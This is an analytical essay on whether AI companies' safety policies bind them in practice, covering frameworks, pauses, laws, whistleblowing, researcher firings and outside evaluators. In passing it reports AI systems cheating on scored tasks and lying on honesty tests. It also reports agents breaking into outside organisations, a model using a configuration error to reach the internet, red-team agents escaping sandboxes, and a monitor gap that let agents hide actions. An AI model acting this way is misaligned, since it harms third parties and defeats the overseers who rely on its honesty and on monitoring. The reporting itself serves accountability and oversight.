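Tests of the models themselves are harder to pass by publishing documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the start-up Gray Swan, which measured, among other things, how often models cheat to get a good score on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Yet two newer Google models were the best at resisting hidden instructions planted by an attacker. These results are better evidence about the products than any policy. But customers also want a model that doesn't cheat, so even a company that didn't care about preventing catastrophe would have reason to do well. The results also don't show whether a company would hold back a model that failed.

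### Counting the safety staff

Glass.ai tried to measure effort instead of paperwork by counting safety staff. It estimated that four leading companies had 373 full-time safety staff, or about 3.4% of their employees. According to Mint, the firm counted generously, including people with vague titles like "member of technical staff" if they might work on safety, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. The count would still have missed anyone who doesn't describe their work online.

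Anthropic objected that 119, its share of the total, "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risk, because it spreads safety work across its teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic's objection has some merit, because many of the people who built its weapons filters into the product were ordinary engineers, whom a search of job titles wouldn't find. But a company that counts safety as part of everyone's job can claim almost any number, and Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing its own count.

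Even an exact count of safety researchers would not measure how much say they have in a company's decisions. A company could employ a thousand of them and still let the sales department set every model's release date.

### Rules that gave way to a release

Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes several releases that written rules should have hindered but apparently didn't.

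In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cyberattacks. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving for a model at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics didn't find the wording ambiguous.

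The same month, Google shipped an upgrade called Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where its predecessor had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises to run new safety tests after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told Gallagher's group that the old model's tests still applied, then that the company had run additional ones. A week later Google announced a new model with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

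Obeying any of these rules would probably have taken some weeks of testing or retraining, far less than the years-long halt that Anthropic feared under its old policy. In each case, the company decided what its own rule meant, and no outside body could overrule it before the release. If companies use their own interpretations to avoid promises that would delay them by weeks, their promises to accept much longer delays deserve little trust.

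### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI, by contrast, paused some work on an unreleased model, Astra, in August 2026. On a Thursday night, its staff concluded that they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in the company's framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called this perhaps the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

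In this case, OpenAI's written policy did impose a requirement. Once a model under development is Critical, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

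The rest of that summer's restraint is harder to attribute to the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its stated reasons were the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A later post links the two-week pause to the incident. OpenAI also wrote that it now needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which suggests that the framework alone wouldn't have led it to take all these steps.

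| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | Whether its framework required this | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work on Astra that fell short of the new controls | Yes, once it treated Astra as possibly Critical | Much of the work was still paused on August 18, and resumed piece by piece |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | Only in part | Ended by August 18 |
| Its largest planned training run | In part, since the run was for future versions of Astra | Restarted on August 28 |
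| Astra's most advanced cyber features | It required adequate safeguards but didn't prescribe this one | A small group of testers got access first |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models, in September | Unclear | Resumed on October 1, after 11 days |

The July incident would have given even an insincere company good reasons to pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into another business, which could have sued, and newspapers were covering the story. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For an engineer at OpenAI, the two-week pause is therefore fairly weak evidence that the company would keep a promise when nothing had gone wrong.

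The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the promises restrain companies. The model had no part in the July attack, and OpenAI acted on its own test results under a category it had created in 2023. But the attack had happened only weeks earlier, and nobody can know how OpenAI would have interpreted the same results without it. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities to customers.

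OpenAI decided for itself when Astra was safe enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the document doesn't specify how confident the company must be in its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". A phrase like "sufficiently minimize" would let the leadership decide it had done enough after a week or a year.

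In this case it took 25 days. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model. In tests imitating the conditions of the July attack, the previous model had tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. If these results are right, OpenAI reduced a real danger. But it designed and graded the tests itself, and because Astra still answers some disguised requests, the other layers of protection need to work.

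### What the restraint cost

OpenAI said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did say that its new system for monitoring models while they train or use tools needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that only wanted to look careful could have found something cheaper. But OpenAI can also use the monitoring to protect itself from its own agents, so the expense doesn't prove that it meant to protect anyone else.

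The limits on Astra's cyber features also inconvenience users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might flag legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might have to review the flagged action before continuing, while a task run through a business's own software would stop. Such interruptions would make the product less appealing, but OpenAI planned to loosen the checks over time and give security professionals wider access, so it was delaying most of this business rather than giving it up.

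The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, which was shorter than the first, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training, so the pause seems to have done more than reassure people, whatever the company's motive.

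It was also an admission that August's overhaul hadn't been enough. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

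Neither pause kept OpenAI's new products off the market for long. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the company's new models that autumn.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Here too, the incidents are a likelier cause than a promise, since in February the company had dropped its pledge to pause.

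Halting outside tests is also an odd kind of restraint, because outsiders could check less of what the models were able to do while the halt lasted. It may still have been necessary if the tests were letting models reach real systems.

Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amodei's November proposals for legislation came with an account of steps Anthropic had already taken unilaterally towards the same ends. These examples were useful to Amodei because he was trying to persuade Congress. Even if Anthropic took the steps out of conviction, they are better evidence of its leaders' views than of its promises' effect. An employee who is pleased by the steps can't point to any rule that would require Anthropic to take more.

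### When a framework becomes law

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect at the start of that year, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

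The European Union's AI Act puts legal obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets certain criteria. The American laws mostly let companies decide what their frameworks contain.

Making a company's safety policy legally binding should help people inside the company who want it followed. A researcher who objects to skipping a test can say that skipping it is illegal, and the company's lawyers have a reason to support her. But those lawyers also have a reason to remove any commitment the company might later break. Enforcing whatever a company writes therefore brings its practice closer to its policy, though the policy may end up addressing less of the danger.

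Anthropic got around this problem by keeping its detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was voluntary. Gallagher reports that shortly before the California law took effect, the company published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. The framework sorts risks into tiers but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues could score only one of the two documents and chose the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

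There is a reasonable defence of keeping a separate legal document. A company that could be fined for missing an experimental target would stop setting such targets, and without the separate document Anthropic might have cut commitments from the policy itself. But a recruit who reads the more impressive policy, and has heard that safety frameworks are now law in California, could easily believe, wrongly, that the state will enforce all the promises in it.

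The fines are small relative to revenue. When Gallagher wrote in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A finding that the company had broken the law would hurt it more than the fine, because banks, hospitals and potential recruits would hear about it. But someone has to discover the violation first, and Gallagher's main complaint is that the laws make nobody responsible for independently checking whether a company followed its framework.

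She doubts that auditors alone would fix this, since a company can easily pass an audit against a weak framework. She would like AI to copy financial accounting, where an expert non-profit board overseen by a federal regulator, rather than the companies, writes the standards that auditors use. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom she quotes, thinks the California law is stronger for not prescribing much, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the right standards. They could both be right, in which case the law is as good as anyone could have written in 2025 and still doesn't restrain the companies much.

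### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of September 2026 includes no fines. It improves on the White House commitments of 2023 in one respect, because it calls for an outside party to assess each company's safety practices. Wang and colleagues criticised the earlier commitments for having no way to monitor whether anyone kept them. But the assessors report to a committee of the company's own board, so employees and the public may never see the findings.

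*AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, points out that the accord doesn't go much further than what leading companies were already promising. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had recently said they would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On this account, signing committed them to almost nothing new, so it reveals little about them.

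According to the newsletter, the most important part of the accord may be a line saying that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. Someone had already filed an antitrust lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. If the accord protects such meetings, it could let companies keep promises that they say they can't keep alone, and it would remove their best excuse for breaking them.

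The accord itself says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate after the November elections. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects that to be hard without weakening a bill until it is barely useful. He sees better prospects for narrower measures that both parties like, including legal protection for AI company employees who report wrongdoing.

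## Whether employees can check the promises and object

Legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing matters to this dispute because the critics' argument depends on staff being unable to tell, or to say, that a promise is empty. An engineer is hard to placate with a safety policy her company ignores if she can see that it is ignored and can complain without losing her job. She also has to want to complain, and she may not if her interests depend too heavily on the company's growth.

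A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters how many employees know about a broken promise and how willing they are to speak. Suppose 20 employees know, and each has a 5% chance of telling someone who can act on it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only three employees know, the chance falls to 14%. If 20 know but fear reduces each one's chance of speaking to 1%, it is 18%. A company that restricts information to protect its trade secrets therefore also makes its broken promises less likely to come out, even if it doesn't intend to.

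### What staff can see

An engineer on a product team can see for herself whether a release date moved and whether new security rules got in her way. She probably can't see how many chips another team received or what the company's lobbyists said in Washington. She also can't easily tell whether testers tried hard to find dangerous abilities in a model, so she has to rely on her colleagues' reports, which are often the same ones the public reads. Even people close to a safeguard can miss a gap in it, as Anthropic's staff did while contractors used the company's models without weapons filters.

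One proposal is for leaders to tell staff how likely they think they are to abandon a policy. This would have helped the engineer who joined Anthropic in the summer of 2025, while the company was working on a replacement for its pledge to pause. She needed an estimate such as "we think there is a 60% chance that we will drop this within a year", because "we might revise this" applies to every policy.

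It is hard to prove a single forecast dishonest, because things with a 10% chance sometimes happen, but a series of forecasts is easier to check. If leaders gave ten unrelated policies a 10% chance each of being dropped, and then dropped five, either they were very unlucky or their forecasts were bad. Honest forecasts would produce a result at least that bad about one time in 600. The main drawback is that the numbers would leak. Legislators and rivals won't be impressed by a policy that leaders themselves expect to abandon, so leaders would be tempted to give staff a more flattering number.

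Another proposal is for a staff liaison to report to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's directors. The trustees don't work at Anthropic, and without a liaison they would hear mostly from executives. A liaison could tell them what staff believed the company had promised, and whether that matched what executives said. But the liaison would need job security and access to more than the complaints people were willing to put in writing, and the Trust would have to act on what it heard.

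OpenAI's board once lacked this kind of information when it badly needed it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the investigation into Altman's dismissal, which cleared the way for him to rejoin the board, gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

### Contracts that kept people quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI also had a way to keep former employees quiet. Much of their pay came as profit units, which work roughly like shares. OpenAI sent departing employees a release to sign, which included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and barred them from telling anyone that the agreement existed. If they didn't sign within 60 days, OpenAI could cancel units they had already earned. It could also exclude them from future share sales, and without a public market, they might never be able to sell their units.

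The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that contained these powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their units. It also released them from the non-disparagement agreements, except where an agreement bound both sides.

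OpenAI's threat to cancel equity could silence departing employees even if the company never carried it out. A researcher who signed the agreement to protect her savings couldn't warn the colleagues she left behind or the recruits who replaced her. So quiet departures from OpenAI before May 2024 are very weak evidence that people left satisfied. In July 2024, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from taking concerns to federal regulators.

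Anthropic's agreements seem to have affected fewer people. Some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and some of the people who signed them couldn't disclose that the clauses existed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 after a critic raised it online. He said that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company was removing the clauses, and that it wouldn't enforce the old ones against anyone with safety concerns.

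One full-time employee had written that he wasn't bound by any such agreement, and that before joining he had checked that he could publicly call a release reckless. His account is consistent with McCandlish's, because a clause in a severance agreement wouldn't be in the contract a new employee signs. So an employee can check his own contract carefully and still not know what the company asks of people who leave. In October 2024 Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone raising safety concerns.

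### The "Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, but much of what worried them was legal.

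They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding money that people have already earned.
2. Give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
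4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because an angry employee may be wrong about both the risk and the harm that publishing a secret would do. The signatories partly conceded this by agreeing that people should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and it published its policy on raising concerns that October.

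The third principle has an exception for trade secrets, which at an AI company can cover a lot of what matters for safety. If a new kind of model is harder to supervise because of its design, an employee may be unable to explain the danger without describing the design.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

That problem was behind the dispute over Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired on October 1, 2026. Many AI models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author. They feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which could make the models more capable but harder to monitor.

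The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets before sharing it.

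Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the logs, and Korbak says the two of them communicated on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had also complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI says its head of safety research wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

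On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak, and its security team questioned several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

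OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In an October 9 statement, research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." The company also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

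The researchers say nobody gave them a written explanation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He and Korbak also say leaders cited their use of disappearing messages. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings.

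Wang heard a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI didn't object to the access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

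Both sides agree that OpenAI inspected the phones and fired the researchers about a week later, and that some of the Signal messages had been deleted automatically. They also agree that all three researchers had argued for changes that could have slowed or exposed the company's work. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations the researchers made after they left. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers shared anything secret and why OpenAI dismissed them. The company hasn't said publicly what information it believes they mishandled, and no independent party is publicly known to have examined the evidence.

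OpenAI had a leak to investigate, and any security team would worry about disappearing messages sent to someone under suspicion. Korbak replies that using such messages is basic good practice in Silicon Valley, which may also be true. The company may have evidence it can't publish without revealing more secrets. But it could have given the three a written explanation in private, and they say it didn't. Without an explanation, their colleagues can't tell what to avoid.

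OpenAI may have made criticism more dangerous even if it had no wish to punish critics. People who work with outside evaluators are the most likely to break a rule about talking to outsiders, so strict enforcement will mainly affect those who help outsiders check the company's promises. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is not a neutral source, but some people have very likely become more cautious.

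OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024, after an internal investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it wasn't clear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Five cases in two and a half years are too few to establish a pattern, especially since most of the details are secret.

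The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR off. Three weeks later OpenAI disclosed its pilot review by METR and Redwood, but that work was done earlier in the year, so it is weak evidence of how the company treated outsiders after October 1.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' attacks. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that he blames a culture of putting growth before safety. OpenAI disputes this, and no court has tested his claims. His complaint says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with subpoena power may need employees to tell it what to ask for.

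### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, which made safety frameworks enforceable, also protects some employees who report problems, namely those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors every quarter.

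If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard should help her if the company mentions a breach of trust but gives no details.

The law might not have helped Korbak and Balesni much. It protects reports to officials and managers, but has no provision for talking to a non-profit like METR. They could argue that OpenAI fired them for their internal warnings about hard-to-monitor models, but they would have to show that they reasonably believed there was a specific danger of catastrophe, not just a worrying trend. An ordinary engineer, whom these provisions don't cover, may be better off relying on California's older law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. Breaking a published safety framework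 can now be such a violation.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report a failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, even when the company has broken no law. A company couldn't make people sign these rights away or force them into private arbitration. Someone who won a case could get their job back with double back pay.

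Neither measure gives employees a general right to take secrets to the press, which the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted as a last resort. This limit is defensible, since some AI secrets would help attackers or reckless rivals. But legal remedies are slow, and an AI company might release several new models before a court decided whether it had wrongly fired an employee for raising concerns.

### What shares do to judgement

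An employee who knows about a broken promise and is free to reveal it can still have a strong financial reason to stay quiet. Suppose an engineer has $4 million in company shares and thinks that revealing the broken promise would force a delay and cut their value by a quarter. She would expect speaking up to cost her $1 million even if nobody retaliated. Her colleagues would lose money too, which could make it harder to speak up because she sees them every day.

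Employees can sell shares for cash even before a company lists on a stock exchange. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Private companies usually decide when these sales happen and who can take part, so anyone who hopes to sell has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

A stock-market listing could make employees more or less likely to object. Before a listing, everyone at the company has a strong interest in avoiding a scandal, and staff often have to wait months afterwards before they can sell their shares. Once they can sell freely, the company loses some of its leverage over them. A researcher who has sold enough to live on can afford to resign or object, but she may also stop worrying about safety.

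Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. By that standard, nearly every employee is a compromised judge of Anthropic's safety. In a related point about setting industry standards, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain much less than company employees from going faster.

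Owning shares doesn't determine what people think. Kokotajlo and Coxon both put large sums at risk, and Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. But someone who plans to give her shares to a cause she cares about still wants them to be worth a lot. This conflict of interest is probably most harmful in doubtful cases, when nobody has lied and an employee has to decide whether a weak test was good enough.

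### What people say when they leave

People who have just resigned are freer to speak, and several have described a gap between principles and practice. In his letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, Mrinank Sharma wrote about the organisation as well as himself, describing it as a place "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no examples. The company thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had led one research team and was not its head of safety. That was a fair correction to some headlines, but it didn't address his claim about pressure.

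David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is notable because he led the writing of the company's safety reports. That work required him to compare what the company did with what it told the public, which few of his colleagues ever do. He also chose those words for as long as he worked there, so he may see the gap more clearly than others or feel it more personally.

Letters like these aren't a fair sample of staff opinion, since contented employees don't write them. But employees who say nothing aren't necessarily content. Some leave quietly to protect their chances of another job in a small industry, and others stay and keep quiet because of their shares. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who left OpenAI in the months before mid-May 2024. Some publicly blamed the company, two had reportedly been fired, and others gave no reason.

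A confidential survey of all employees, run by someone the company doesn't control, would be more informative than any number of resignation letters. It could show whether employees know what their employer has promised, think it will keep its word and would feel safe reporting a breach. Outsiders who now work inside the companies could try a survey like this.

### Evaluators inside the building

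METR has had a team inside Anthropic since October 2026. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that the company wouldn't be able to silence the six evaluators. Anthropic can't stop them from giving their verdict, but it has much more power to stop them from disclosing their evidence.

According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, the terms of METR's access largely follow the plan Amodei set out in September. METR's staff have more access than other evaluators and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publicly question any redaction Anthropic demands.

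| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third, which METR has | Similar to an employee's | Much like the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, the danger that the missing filters were meant to address. SecureBio needs permission to publish, though Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

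The ban on showing METR a model's architecture also matters, because the dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about designs that hide a model's reasoning, and METR couldn't inspect such a design at Anthropic. It might still notice the effect if a model solved hard problems while writing down very little. Anthropic says information about architecture has a high risk of leaking. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents at METR in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

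The first big test of the redaction terms came within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to any particular redaction.

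METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain what to make of it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had warned about this situation in September. She argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views, because there are no settled methods for judging whether humans might lose control of AI. Publishing the evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

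Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, which could compromise the evaluators' independence. METR is more independent than most. It doesn't take payment from AI companies for its assessments, though they have given it free access to models, and it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its public criticism of Anthropic's February risk report suggests that it is willing to annoy the company. But it still depends on companies for access. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a business selling services built on Claude, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate.

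OpenAI's pilot was much smaller. One employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of what METR could share. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses, so even a short visit can be useful, but a company can prepare for a three-week visit in a way it can't for a permanent team.

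Embedded evaluators could also make it safer for employees to speak up. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR, except for a few listed categories, so an engineer who does so is following instructions. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for talking to auditors, and METR has proposed that they allow private interviews with staff. An employee who has seen the redacted evidence could then tell METR, in confidence, that its report had missed something. Her shares could still give her a reason to stay quiet, but she wouldn't have to resign or break her contract to speak.
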